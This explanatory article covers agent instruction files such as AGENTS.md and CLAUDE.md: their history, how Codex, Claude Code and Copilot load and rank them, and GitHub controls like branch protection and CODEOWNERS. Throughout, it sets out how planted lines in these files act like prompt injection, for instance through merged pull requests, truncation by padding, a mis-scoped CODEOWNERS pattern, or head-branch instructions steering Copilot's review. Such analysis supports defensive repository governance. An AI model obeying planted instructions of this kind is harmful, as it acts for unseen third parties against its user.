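# Agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md and the authority coding agents give them

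## What agent instruction files are

An agent instruction file is a text file in a software repository that AI programming tools look for by name and load as guidance. The most common name is `AGENTS.md`; others are `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules` and `copilot-instructions.md`. Programmers use these files to record what a newcomer to the project would have to learn, such as how to build the code, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Because the tools load the file automatically, anyone who can edit it has some influence over every such tool later used in the repository.

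Suppose a developer asks one of these tools to fix a bug in a web application. The repository's AGENTS.md file contains a sample line from the format's website, "Always run `pnpm lint` and `pnpm test` before committing." (pnpm is a package manager for JavaScript, and `pnpm test` runs the project's test script.) The tool fixes the faulty function, runs `pnpm test`, sees a failure and corrects it. The developer never asked for tests, but the format's maintainers intend this behaviour. They write that an agent will run the test commands a project lists and try to fix failures before it finishes. Their sample file also includes an instruction to add tests for any changed code, "even if nobody asked."

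The tool in the example is a coding agent, a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. The model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, assembles the prompt, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results and enforces permissions. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor (a code editor) each have their own harness. In the example, the harness found AGENTS.md and added its text to the prompt. Each part of a prompt has a label called the prompt role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), which signals to the model how much weight that part has.

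Once the fix works, the developer or the agent usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository that someone with write access reviews and merges. An edit to AGENTS.md can go through the same process, since the file is under version control with the rest of the code.

### What the files are for

A coding agent starts each session without memory of the last one. According to Anthropic's Claude Code manual, every session begins with a fresh context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A model may be proficient in JavaScript but lack details about the project, such as that it uses pnpm rather than npm, or that nobody should edit the files in one folder because a script regenerates them. Human contributors pick up such details through code review, as Zarzycki (2026) points out in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, but an agent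 often starts a task without that history.

In HackerNoon's *The Complete Guide to AI Agent Memory Files*, a developer describes correcting Claude Code on the same few points in every session for three months (pnpm, not npm; `make test-integration`, not pytest), because each correction was lost when the session closed. The developer says forty lines in CLAUDE.md ended the problem. Anthropic similarly advises adding a line when Claude makes a mistake for the second time, or when the user types a correction they already typed last session. Researchers disagree about whether the files make agents better at their tasks overall.

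A README could hold the same facts, but the AGENTS.md maintainers argue for a separate file because build steps and testing details would clutter a document that people open for a quick start. An AGENTS.md file is ordinary Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) with no required fields, and its author can choose any headings.

Zarzycki used language models to split the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of popular GitHub repositories into 341,852 statements and classify them. The median project's instructions are 818 words long. In a sample of 992 repositories, on average about 53% of a project's statements were rules and 30% were descriptions. The rest were references, such as commands and pointers. About 79% of repositories had rules on the agent's own behaviour, and half had a rule about checking the work before declaring it done. These classifications are rough. When Zarzycki classified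 60 statements by hand, the labels matched the models' about 80% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but at most half the time on its subject area.

### The names and the tools behind them

Vendors at first chose their own file names, and most of those names are still in use. Zarzycki checked 22,854 public GitHub repositories in thirteen programming languages, all with recent activity and at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The table shows how many of them had a file with each name on 16 October 2026.

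| File or folder | Tool | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Shared format, first used with OpenAI's Codex | 4,954 (21.7%) |
| `CLAUDE.md` | Anthropic's Claude Code | 3,440 (15.1%) |
| `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | GitHub Copilot | 1,024 (4.5%) |
| `.cursor/rules/` | Cursor | 347 (1.5%) |
| `.github/instructions/` | GitHub Copilot | 273 (1.2%) |
| `GEMINI.md` | Google's Gemini CLI | 179 (0.8%) |
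| `.cursorrules` | Cursor | 94 (0.4%) |
| `.windsurfrules` | Windsurf | 20 (0.1%) |

The counts for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md cover only a repository's top folder, so they miss the files that large projects place in subfolders. For example, OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files when the maintainers wrote their guide. Cursor's files also go by an older name, "rules files", which the 2025 disclosure of attacks with hidden Unicode text (characters that editors do not display but a model still receives) uses.

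### From one file per vendor to a shared format

A team with three agents had to keep three copies of the same advice. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) describes how such copies drift apart when people update one and forget the others. Complaints about this grew in the spring of 2025. According to AIMultiple, Sourcegraph, which makes code-search tools, proposed a single file called AGENT.md, and OpenAI secured the agents.md domain soon afterwards. Several tools settled on the plural name, AGENTS.md, over June and July. Socket's *AGENTS.md Gains Traction as an Open Format for AI Coding Agents* lists Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Jules and Factory as early adopters. The AIMultiple and Socket accounts are both second-hand, and they differ by some weeks on when the tools switched.

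The earliest first-hand dates for AGENTS.md are from August 2025. OpenAI (2025) gives that month as the release date, and the first commit on the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* project page is dated 19 August. The file was previously named AGENT.md, and the maintainers' migration advice includes a command that renames it to AGENTS.md and leaves a link for older tools.

OpenAI describes AGENTS.md as an internal solution to Codex's need for a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements. The maintainers' website credits the format to a joint effort that included Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. Both accounts can be true if Codex was the first to use the file and the open format came later, as *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) states.

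On 9 December 2025 OpenAI transferred the AGENTS.md format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Block co-founded the fund. OpenAI wrote that the transfer would keep any single company from controlling the format's direction. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced two more founding projects the same day: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Block's goose, an open-source agent.

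Anthropic had thus helped to found the body that looks after AGENTS.md while its own coding agent did not load the file. On GitHub a user, DylanLIiii, in *Feature Request*, asked the company to support it and complained that CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one tool. As late as July 2026 Griffiths was still describing the workaround, an import line or a symbolic link (a file that merely points to another). Support came on 18 September 2026 in version 2.1.277 of Claude Code, which by default reads AGENTS.md when it finds no CLAUDE.md. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, objected two days later. An agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it need different orders, on this view, and a common file name does not make the tools interpret the file alike. (Sarajčić writes for Kogen, a tool that gives each kind of agent its own instructions.)

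The commonly cited adoption figure for AGENTS.md is 60,000. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, but did not explain how they were counted. The maintainers' website, revised since the handover, still gives "over 60k". Socket had earlier cited a figure of 20,000 from the same website. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara, Müller and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 60,000 figure and credits it to the website. All these figures therefore come from the people who promote the format.

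Zarzycki's census is newer and independent, but it can't update the figure of 60,000 because it leaves out projects with fewer than 1,000 stars. Of the repositories it covers, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the top folder. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. New adopters are also moving toward the shared name, AGENTS.md. The share starting with CLAUDE.md fell from 73.7% in January to August 2025 to 17.1% since May 2026. Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 have a CLAUDE.md that defers to AGENTS.md. A year earlier, in *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li, Kashiwa and colleagues (2025) searched repositories already associated with coding agents and found 922 CLAUDE.md files, 694 AGENTS.md files and 687 for Copilot.

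Griffiths considers the strongest argument for a shared file to be that a correction becomes "one diff for every compliant agent to pick up the moment it merges" (a diff is the record of a change). A malicious edit would also reach every compliant agent once it merged.

### Instructions, and text the agent happens to read

An agent may read many kinds of text in a repository during a task, such as the README, code comments, error messages and old bug reports. If a comment in a source file reads "clear the logs folder before running this", the agent should treat it as information about the code that one programmer wrote for others, and continue with what the developer asked for.

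The harness searches for an instruction file by name and loads it automatically, as guidance for the work to come. The AGENTS.md maintainers describe their aim as giving agents "a clear, predictable place for instructions", and Anthropic defines CLAUDE.md files as "instructions you write to give Claude persistent context". So an agent that runs `pnpm test` because of a line in AGENTS.md is correctly treating the file as instructions.

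Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. If an attacker plants that text in a web page or a code comment, the attack works only when the model mistakes data for instructions, which developers train models not to do. An attacker who gets a line into AGENTS.md does not need the model to make this mistake, because the tool's makers told the agent to follow that file. Repository authority is a convenient name for the influence that text gains from being in such a file, whoever wrote it.

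Anthropic's phrase "instructions you write" fits a developer who works alone, but in a shared repository the writer may be a colleague, a former employee or a stranger whose pull request someone merged. Anthropic allows for this in at least one place. Claude Code asks for approval before a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working directory, which Anthropic says protects against files that other people commit.

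The harness determines whether a text counts as instruction or as data, regardless of the text's wording. Zarzycki used Claude models to classify thousands of these files, and every prompt included a direction to treat them as data. Conversely, a single import line in CLAUDE.md can load a README as part of the instructions. After the September update to Claude Code, an AGENTS.md file that it had treated as ordinary repository text in August could become an instruction file without any edit, provided no CLAUDE.md took precedence. Zarzycki counted 2,566 repositories with an AGENTS.md but no CLAUDE.md in the top folder.

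Even so, agents may not always obey the files. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and Griffiths likewise notes that developers can use a line in AGENTS.md to tell an agent to leave a file alone but cannot guarantee that it will. A model may also refuse a planted order that it recognises as harmful. But Zarzycki found that 74% of the directives in these files come without a reason, so an attacker's unexplained order to run some command before committing would look much like the lines around it.

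## How coding tools load the files and rank their instructions

AGENTS.md has no effect until a harness finds the file and copies its text into the prompt. Each harness has its own rules for this, which determine whose instructions reach the agent and which instruction prevails when two conflict. Codex is the easiest to examine because OpenAI publishes its source code as well as a manual. Anthropic publishes a manual for Claude Code but not the source, so *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the code of eleven harnesses, relies on a snapshot of Claude Code that was in circulation.

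### How Codex finds the files

Codex collects its instruction files once, when a session starts. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the steps:

1. Codex looks in the user's own settings folder, normally `~/.codex`, for a global file that applies to every project. It takes `AGENTS.override.md` if that file exists and has text in it, and otherwise `AGENTS.md`.
2. It finds the project root, usually the top folder of the Git repository. From there it walks down to the working directory, which is the folder where the user started it.
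3. In each folder along that path it looks for `AGENTS.override.md`, then `AGENTS.md`, then any further names the user has configured. It takes at most one file per folder.
4. It joins the files in that order, with the global file first and the working directory's file last.

If someone starts Codex in a repository's `services/payments` folder, Codex checks for instruction files in the repository's top folder, then `services`, then `services/payments`. It does not look in `services/search` or in any folder below `services/payments`.

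An AGENTS.override.md file replaces the AGENTS.md in the same directory. OpenAI suggests overrides for temporary changes and for teams that need different rules. But a newly committed override can also disable an AGENTS.md that a team has reviewed, so a project that requires approval for changes to AGENTS.md needs to require it for AGENTS.override.md too.

None of these steps compares the files or removes contradictions. OpenAI says closer files override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt", so the ranking works only if the model treats the later text as replacing the earlier text.

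The user's global file loads first, so it ranks lowest. OpenAI's sample global file includes the line "Ask for confirmation before adding new production dependencies." If a repository's AGENTS.md has an instruction to install whatever packages are needed, that instruction loads later and overrides the user's preference. This order makes sense for matters of style, since a team's conventions should usually override one person's habits. It is harder to defend for a precaution someone has set for their own machine.

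Codex has not always matched its documentation. Bolin (2025), in *core-agent-ide/AGENTS.md*, added AGENTS.md support to the Rust version of Codex in May 2025. In August, Rose (2025), in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs*, changed the loader to read every AGENTS.md between the working directory and the Git root, explaining that the documentation already described this behavior. (Both commit messages are in a public copy of the Codex repository.) Until then, a team that relied on the documentation could have had files that Codex never loaded. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to list its instruction sources or checking the session log. The log is safer because the model may list its sources incorrectly.

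### What happens at the size limit

Codex accepts 32 KiB of project instructions by default, or roughly 5,000 words of English. Most projects are far below that limit, given the median of 818 words in Zarzycki's survey, but large repositories with several nested files can reach it.

Codex keeps a running byte budget as it loads instruction files. If a file exceeds the remaining budget, Codex loads only as many bytes as fit and logs a warning. Once the budget reaches zero, it loads nothing from later files. OpenAI's guide is ambiguous about the file that crosses the limit. It says in one place that Codex "stops adding files" and mentions truncation in another.

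If the shop has no global file, a 30 KiB AGENTS.md in the top folder and a 4 KiB one in `services/payments`, Codex loads the top folder's file first, which uses 30 of the 32 KiB allowed. It then reads the first 2 KiB of the payments file and discards the rest. OpenAI's sample rules for a payments team include "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel." If that line is in the second half of the file, the model never receives it.

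The size limit therefore falls on the file closest to the work, which is supposed to take precedence, because files further away get space first. Someone who cannot edit the payments file can still weaken it by making the root file longer. This can also happen unintentionally as a shared file grows over the years.

Users can raise the limit, and OpenAI's sample configuration doubles it. The guide also suggests splitting instructions across nested folders, which helps only if the text moves out of the folders Codex reads for the task. For example, moving the search team's rules from the root file into `services/search` frees space for payments work, but moving them into `services` doesn't, because Codex reads that folder for payments work too.

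### Where the text goes in the prompt

Codex sends the model a list of items, each with a role. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) ranks the roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. The developer role belongs to whoever built the application, so a software developer using Codex has the user role.

The prompt opens with a system message from OpenAI's server, the definitions of the available tools and Codex's built-in instructions. In the payments example, the rest of it looks like this when the session starts:

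| Order | Text | Role | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules on the sandbox and permissions | developer | OpenAI |
| 2 | Extra instructions from the Codex settings file, if any | developer | The person using Codex |
| 3 | Root AGENTS.md (30 KiB) | user | Anyone whose changes the project merged |
| 4 | Payments AGENTS.md (first 2 KiB) | user | Anyone whose changes the project merged |
| 5 | Working directory and shell | user | Codex, automatically |
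| 6 | "Fix the rounding error in refunds" | user | The person using Codex |

OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the instruction files share a message. Bolin describes one message that contains all the files, but according to OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, each file gets its own message, under a heading that gives the folder's path. The accounts agree on the user role and the order of the files, which together determine how the instructions rank.

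The AGENTS.md maintainers say that when a file conflicts with the user's instructions, "explicit user chat prompts override everything." In Codex, the request in row 6 has the same role as the files in rows 3 and 4, so it takes priority because it comes later. This fits OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, under which an instruction gives way when a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant.

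That rule protects the user only when instructions conflict. A request to fix a rounding error doesn't contradict a line in AGENTS.md about running a certain script before each commit, so the agent should do both. Everyone wants this for ordinary project rules, but it also means a planted line can take effect without overriding the user's request.

### Files outside the starting path

The AGENTS.md maintainers define the closest file as the one nearest to the file the agent edits, but Codex's loader measures from the working directory. If the user starts Codex in the shop's top folder and asks for a fix in `services/payments`, the loader collects only the root AGENTS.md, even if `services/payments` has its own.

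OpenAI filled this gap with instructions in Codex's built-in prompt. An AGENTS.md file applied to everything in its folder and subfolders, and the model had to obey every such file that covered anything it changed. If two files conflicted, the more deeply nested one won. Direct instructions from the system, developer or user took precedence over any AGENTS.md file. The model also had to check for further AGENTS.md files when it worked in a subfolder or outside the starting folder.

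The passage protected users more than the role labels do, because it explicitly ranked the files below the user's own instructions. It also stated that the root file's text came with the developer message, but Bolin's January 2026 account puts that text under the user role. OpenAI may have moved the text from one role to the other, or the wording may have been imprecise.

The starter prompt that OpenAI now recommends to people who build their own harness around its Codex models does not include the passage. The same guide briefly states that the model "has been trained to closely adhere to these instructions". If training has replaced the passage, outsiders have lost a rule they could read, including its clause that the user's instructions come first. Experiments are needed to measure how closely the models adhere.

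If the loader misses an AGENTS.md file and the model opens it by running a command, the text comes back as tool output, with the tool role. The same payments file can therefore arrive as a user message or as tool output, depending only on the folder where the session began.

### How Claude Code differs

Claude Code searches in the other direction. According to Anthropic, it starts in the working directory and walks up the folder tree, collecting each CLAUDE.md and any CLAUDE.local.md, a private file that users keep out of version control. It also loads the user's personal file and, in companies that have one, a centrally managed file that individual users cannot exclude, and it joins all of these files together. CLAUDE.md has no size cap, so the payments file in the example would load in full, although Anthropic advises staying under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

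When Claude reads a file in a subfolder of the working directory, Claude Code adds that subfolder's CLAUDE.md to the conversation. A session that starts at the top of the shop's repository therefore loads the payments rules once Claude reads a file in the payments folder, without relying on the model to look for them. Rules in `.claude/rules/` can also be set to load only when Claude reads a file that matches a given pattern. The drawback is that Claude Code can add instructions during a task, after the user last checked them. The `/memory` command lists what has loaded so far.

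Instructions in the root file also outlast instructions in the chat. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code compacts it into a shorter version, then rereads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk. Instructions the user only typed in the chat may be lost, so Anthropic advises copying them into CLAUDE.md. As a result, a line somebody else committed last year may influence the agent more than the user's instruction two hours ago not to touch the database.

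According to Anthropic's manual, more specific locations take precedence over broader ones, which, read literally, would place a project's file above the organisation-wide one. Project rules also have priority over the user's personal rules, as in Codex. But Anthropic warns that when two rules contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily", so a team can't be sure this order will hold. Anthropic tells companies to put anything that must hold into managed settings, which the harness enforces "regardless of what Claude decides to do".

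Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message after the system prompt, so the two best-documented harnesses use the same role for instruction files. A Claude Code user who wants an instruction at the system level has to pass it with a command-line option at every launch.

Claude Code also strips block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before passing the text to Claude, so maintainers can leave notes for one another. Claude still sees the comments if it opens the file with its reading tool.

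If a repository already has an AGENTS.md file, Anthropic's manual recommends adding a CLAUDE.md that imports it. Claude Code then loads the imported text first, followed by any instructions below the import line.

### Copilot, Cursor, Gemini CLI and the rest

There is less evidence for the other tools, and some of it is second-hand. A reference page on AGENTS.md by the GitHub user cameronbrooks11 summarises several of them. Cursor reads the file from the project root and from subfolders, as a plain alternative to its own `.cursor/rules/`. GitHub Copilot's coding agent accepts AGENTS.md files anywhere in the repository and gives precedence to the one nearest the working directory. Windsurf always applies the root file but applies a subfolder's file only within that subfolder.

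Gemini CLI and Aider load AGENTS.md only after a setting is changed, and the AGENTS.md maintainers give the line to add for each. If a repository has an AGENTS.md but no GEMINI.md, Codex can therefore load its instructions while Gemini CLI with default settings does not. Switching tools can also change which instructions are loaded, and Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open-source harness, can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably.

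Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven harnesses in that study rely on fixed methods such as text search, file-name patterns and automatic discovery of Markdown files. None searches code by similarity of meaning, which would pick out passages related to the task. An instruction file gets into the prompt because of its name and location, whether or not its contents are relevant, so a line about deployment loads even when the request is to correct a spelling mistake.

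### What "the closest file wins" leaves open

The maintainers' rule that the closest AGENTS.md takes precedence could mean that a tool loads only the nearest file, or that it loads all of them and follows the nearest one where they disagree. Codex does the latter, ordering the files from root to leaf.

The difference shows up in OpenAI's sample files. The root file tells Codex to run `npm run lint` before opening a pull request, and the payments file tells it to use `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`. An agent that received both files would run the lint check and the payments tests. An agent that received only the payments file would skip the lint check, because that file doesn't repeat the rule.

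Loading every instruction file is more convenient for teams, because they can write a shared rule once. It also means that a line in the root file reaches every session in every folder below it. A payments team can add its own rules, but adding them doesn't keep an unwanted root instruction out of the prompt. The team would have to notice the line and contradict it, or replace the root file with an override. If tools loaded only the nearest file, such a line would reach fewer sessions, but teams would have to copy shared rules into every folder.

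In either case, the harness does not resolve contradictions between files it has already joined. The model has to detect the conflict and identify which instruction came later. That is easy with "use npm" and "use pnpm", but harder when one file contains a general rule about caution and another contains a specific command.

### How the author disappears

If the shop's root file has a line telling agents to run a clean-up script before each commit, any contributor to the repository may have written it, and so may an agent. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends that when Codex makes a wrong assumption about a codebase, the user should have it update AGENTS.md so that the correction persists.

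Git records who last changed each line and in which commit, but the harness reads the file from disk and sends its text without that record. In the format of the *Codex Prompting Guide*, the only label is the folder's path, such as `services/payments`, which doesn't show who wrote a line, when they wrote it or whether anyone reviewed it. A model with access to the command line could look up the history, but none of the documented loading steps include this.

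Text with the user role doesn't always come from the user. In the payments example, four items have that role, and the person at the keyboard typed only one of them. OpenAI's Model Spec allows for this, describing the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The role therefore indicates how much weight the model should give a text, but little about where the text came from.

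Folder trust, in which the user declares a folder safe before the harness loads its files, doesn't restore the information about who wrote the instructions. The user makes one decision that covers everyone who has ever written in the folder.

This loss also makes prompt injection harder to recognise. A stranger's line in AGENTS.md starts out as "external content", which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) identifies as the source of such attacks. Once the tool loads the file, the line appears among the user's messages, and the model can judge its origin only from its wording and the folder heading.

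### What the vendors say about the files' authority

OpenAI's Model Spec mentions agent instruction files by name. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by level, starting with fixed rules from OpenAI, then system, developer and user messages, then default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has delegated it to them.

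OpenAI gives AGENTS.md as an example of that delegation. If someone requests a new feature, OpenAI expects the coding assistant to follow the directions it finds in the project's AGENTS and README files, and in any code comments that bear on the work. The delegation is implicit because the user never mentions these files. OpenAI also includes more sources than the harnesses do, since a README or a comment can gain some of the same authority without any special loading.

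The authority is conditional. The model should ignore instructions in tool output that are clearly unrelated to the task, and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but it could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. For the line about the clean-up script, the model would check what the script does before running it.

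OpenAI tells the model to consider how much the user probably controls and knows about a text. It rates an AGENTS.md checked into the current directory as likely more trustworthy than a file called `stuff.txt` in a downloads folder, and it gives a random web page no trust. This ranking makes sense for a project that the user helps to run. In a repository the user has just cloned, the same reasoning favors trusting AGENTS.md less, because the user has no control over the file and may never have opened it.

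The Spec discusses AGENTS files as tool output, which has no authority until the user delegates some, but Codex's loader delivers them in user messages, where plain text has the user's authority from the start. The format in the *Codex Prompting Guide* also wraps each file in XML-style tags, and the Spec counts XML in any message as quoted text. Depending on how the Spec is read, the same line has either the user's full authority or only the authority the user has implicitly delegated. OpenAI says it trained the model to adhere closely to these files, which suggests that in practice the model leans toward obeying them.

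The Spec does have a more general safeguard, which is that the model should lean toward asking before it takes any consequential action when the provenance of an instruction is unclear. One of OpenAI's examples is close to a planted instruction file. A user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, and an attacker has altered the page. The assistant should notice that the page now includes an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, and check with the user. But it notices because that instruction is alarming, so an altered page with a routine instruction would give it no reason to stop.

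The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that the Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models, and that it covers the model, not the whole product. That may explain why the Spec and the Codex loader don't match.

Anthropic's manual for Claude Code discusses the authority of CLAUDE.md mainly in terms of how reliably Claude follows it. Claude reads the file and tries to follow it, but there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", particularly when instructions are vague or conflict. The manual does not rank the file against what the user types in the chat, and it has no counterpart to OpenAI's test for instructions that seem unrelated or risky. Anthropic advises companies to put coding style and reminders about handling data in CLAUDE.md, and to use settings to block particular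 tools, commands or file paths.

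## Who can change an instruction file

By default, Git and GitHub protect the shop's AGENTS.md no more than a README. Its text can change or enter a repository in five ordinary ways, some of which require no approval.

| Route | Who has to approve | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commit | Nobody, unless the branch has protection | Nothing beforehand; colleagues can find the change in the history |
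| Pull request from an outsider | Someone with write access | The changed lines, among all the others in the request |
| Template or shared rules copied in | The person who copies them | The whole file, if they read it |
| Fork | The person who makes the fork | Nothing in particular, since the file comes with the rest of the code |
| Edit by a coding agent | The agent's user, if the harness asks first | The proposed edit |

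Installed packages and downloads can also write such files, without approval from anyone on the project.

### Commits, copies and forks

Anyone with write permission can add a line to AGENTS.md directly on an unprotected branch. That may be two maintainers in a small project or every engineer in a company. They can instruct the agent on their own machine without committing the line, because the harness reads the file from disk.

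An outsider can change an instruction file only through a pull request. In a request that touches forty files, a one-line change to AGENTS.md is no more prominent than a corrected comment, but once merged it will affect every later session that loads the file. The diff view may also omit hidden Unicode text.

Copied files are harder to review. GitHub's *Customize code review*, a tutorial on writing instructions for Copilot, refers readers to a public collection called Awesome GitHub Copilot for examples. When a developer copies a file from such a collection, Git records the developer as the author of every line and does not record who originally wrote it. A reviewer sees perhaps a hundred new lines of general advice, with no earlier version to compare them against. Later changes to the original, good or bad, do not reach the copy.

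A fork is a copy of a whole repository, including its instruction files, under another account. The fork's owner can edit those files without the original maintainers' permission. When the owner updates the fork from the original repository, any new instructions arrive with the new code. The fork also includes the project's list of code owners, but according to GitHub's *About code owners*, a pull request within a fork triggers review requests only if the listed people have write access to the fork.

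### Agents that write their own instructions

Coding agents can also write the first version of the file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual command, `/init`. In Codex, `/init` sends the model a built-in prompt to inspect the repository and summarise its structure, build and test commands, coding conventions, testing guidelines and pull request requirements. For Copilot, users can paste in a prompt from GitHub to have the agent add a `copilot-instructions.md` file. According to the prompt, the agent will do this "only one time per repository".

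Copilot's cloud agent works through pull requests, so a person can read its changes to an instruction file before they reach the main branch. An agent on a developer's own machine writes straight to disk, and how much the developer sees depends on the harness's permissions. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that these permissions can allow every use of a tool, require approval for each use, or forbid it. A developer who approves each edit sees a new line before the harness saves it, while one who has allowed all edits may first notice the line in the next commit, or not notice it at all.

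OpenAI recommends asking the agent to add a rule after a mistake, and the same permissions apply when a user does this. The agent chooses the wording, so it may write a broader rule than the user intended. For example, "Don't touch the refunds table in this task" could become a standing ban on changing that table.

An agent's summary can also give text more authority than it had. Suppose an old README in the shop's repository recommends a deployment script from a stranger's website. If `/init` copies the recommendation into AGENTS.md as the way to deploy, later sessions load it as an instruction, and the developer who committed the file is listed as its author in the repository's history.

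Such a line may take effect during the current session, because Claude Code rereads the root CLAUDE.md whenever it compacts a conversation.

### What branch protection requires

Branch protection is a set of rules that an administrator attaches to a branch. The most relevant rule requires a certain number of approving reviews from people with write permission before anyone can merge a pull request. With this rule on, collaborators can no longer push directly to the branch and must open a pull request that someone else approves.

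The default settings leave some gaps, which GitHub's *About protected branches* sets out:

- The rules do not apply to administrators, or to people with a special bypass permission, unless the project chooses to include them. An agent that pushes with an administrator's credentials presumably enjoys the same exemption.
- An approval stays valid when the author adds further commits. Someone could get a harmless change approved and then add a line to AGENTS.md before the merge.
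- Private repositories need a paid plan to have branch protection at all.

Maintainers can keep commits added after an approval from being merged unreviewed in two ways. They can have GitHub cancel an approval whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer approved, or they can require approval of the latest commits from someone other than the last person who pushed. GitHub recommends the first option for maintainers worried about what it calls "hijacked" pull requests. It also seems the better choice for instruction files, since a single line added after approval can change what an agent does.

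Even with all of this in place, anyone with write permission can give the approval. The person who approves a change to AGENTS.md may be a colleague who came to review the refund code and has never used a coding agent.

### Code owners, and a pattern that misses a file

A project can use a file called CODEOWNERS to name who should approve changes to particular files. It lists file patterns, each followed by the people or teams who own the matching files. When a pull request changes one of those files, GitHub requests a review from its owners, but not while the pull request is a draft. Approval from an owner is mandatory only if an administrator has turned on that requirement, and one owner's approval is enough even if the pattern has several owners.

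Suppose the shop's lead developers want to approve all changes to agent instructions, and add this line:

`/AGENTS.md @shop/leads`

The line covers only the root file. CODEOWNERS patterns follow most of the rules for `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should leave out of version control. According to Git's documentation, a slash at the start or in the middle of a `.gitignore` pattern ties it to one place in the folder tree, and a pattern without such a slash can match at any depth. GitHub lists three parts of the `.gitignore` syntax that do not work in CODEOWNERS, and none concerns slashes. In GitHub's examples, `/docs/` covers only the docs folder at the root, while `apps/` covers every folder called apps.

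A pull request that edits only `services/payments/AGENTS.md` therefore needs no approval from the leads. But an agent started in the payments folder loads that file after the root file and gives it precedence, so the edit can override the general instructions that the leads have protected.

Removing the slash makes the pattern match both files. The order of lines then matters, because GitHub uses the last pattern that matches a file.

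| Lines in CODEOWNERS, from top to bottom | Owner of the root AGENTS.md | Owner of the payments AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| `/AGENTS.md @shop/leads` | Leads | Nobody |
| `AGENTS.md @shop/leads` | Leads | Leads |
| `AGENTS.md @shop/leads`<br>`/services/payments/ @shop/payments` | Leads | Payments team |
| `/services/payments/ @shop/payments`<br>`AGENTS.md @shop/leads` | Leads | Leads |

A project that starts with the correct pattern can thus stop requiring the leads' approval for agent instructions in the payments folder when someone adds an ordinary line for that folder at the bottom. A later line such as `*.md @shop/docs` would be worse, because it would put the documentation team in charge of approving every Markdown instruction file. Letting the payments team approve its own agent instructions may be sensible, but the project should decide that deliberately. CODEOWNERS can't require approval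 from both the leads and the payments team, because approval from either would satisfy the rule.

Every other file name needs its own line, including `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` and `copilot-instructions.md`. If a `CLAUDE.md` imports `docs/style.md`, that document is part of the instructions and needs the same owner. Patterns are case-sensitive, but file names on a Mac usually are not, so a harness that tries to open `AGENTS.md` there could open a file committed as `agents.md`, which the pattern does not cover.

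Mistakes in CODEOWNERS are easy to miss. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team lacks write access. The simplest check is to open the payments file on GitHub and hover over the shield icon in its header to see the owner and the CODEOWNERS line that assigns it.

Anyone with write permission can edit CODEOWNERS too, so GitHub advises giving that file an owner. Without one, a collaborator could remove the AGENTS.md line in a pull request approved by any colleague, then change AGENTS.md in the next.

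### Which branch the agent reads

A pull request proposes merging a head branch, which contains the change, into a base branch. If an agent reviewing the request takes its instructions from the head branch, whoever opened the request can write instructions for the reviewer.

GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced on 17 July that Copilot code review now reads custom instructions from a pull request's head branch instead of its base branch, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. A pull request's author can therefore change the instructions used to review it. This applies to `copilot-instructions.md`, AGENTS.md, path-specific instruction files, and agent skills (instructions an agent loads for particular kinds of task). The same update added support for CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md, which gives the author more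 file names to choose from.

An outsider could change the shop's refund code and, in the same pull request, add a line to AGENTS.md that discourages review comments on the payments folder. Until July, Copilot would have reviewed that request under the shop's existing instructions and applied the new line only after a maintainer merged it. Now Copilot applies the line when it reviews that same request.

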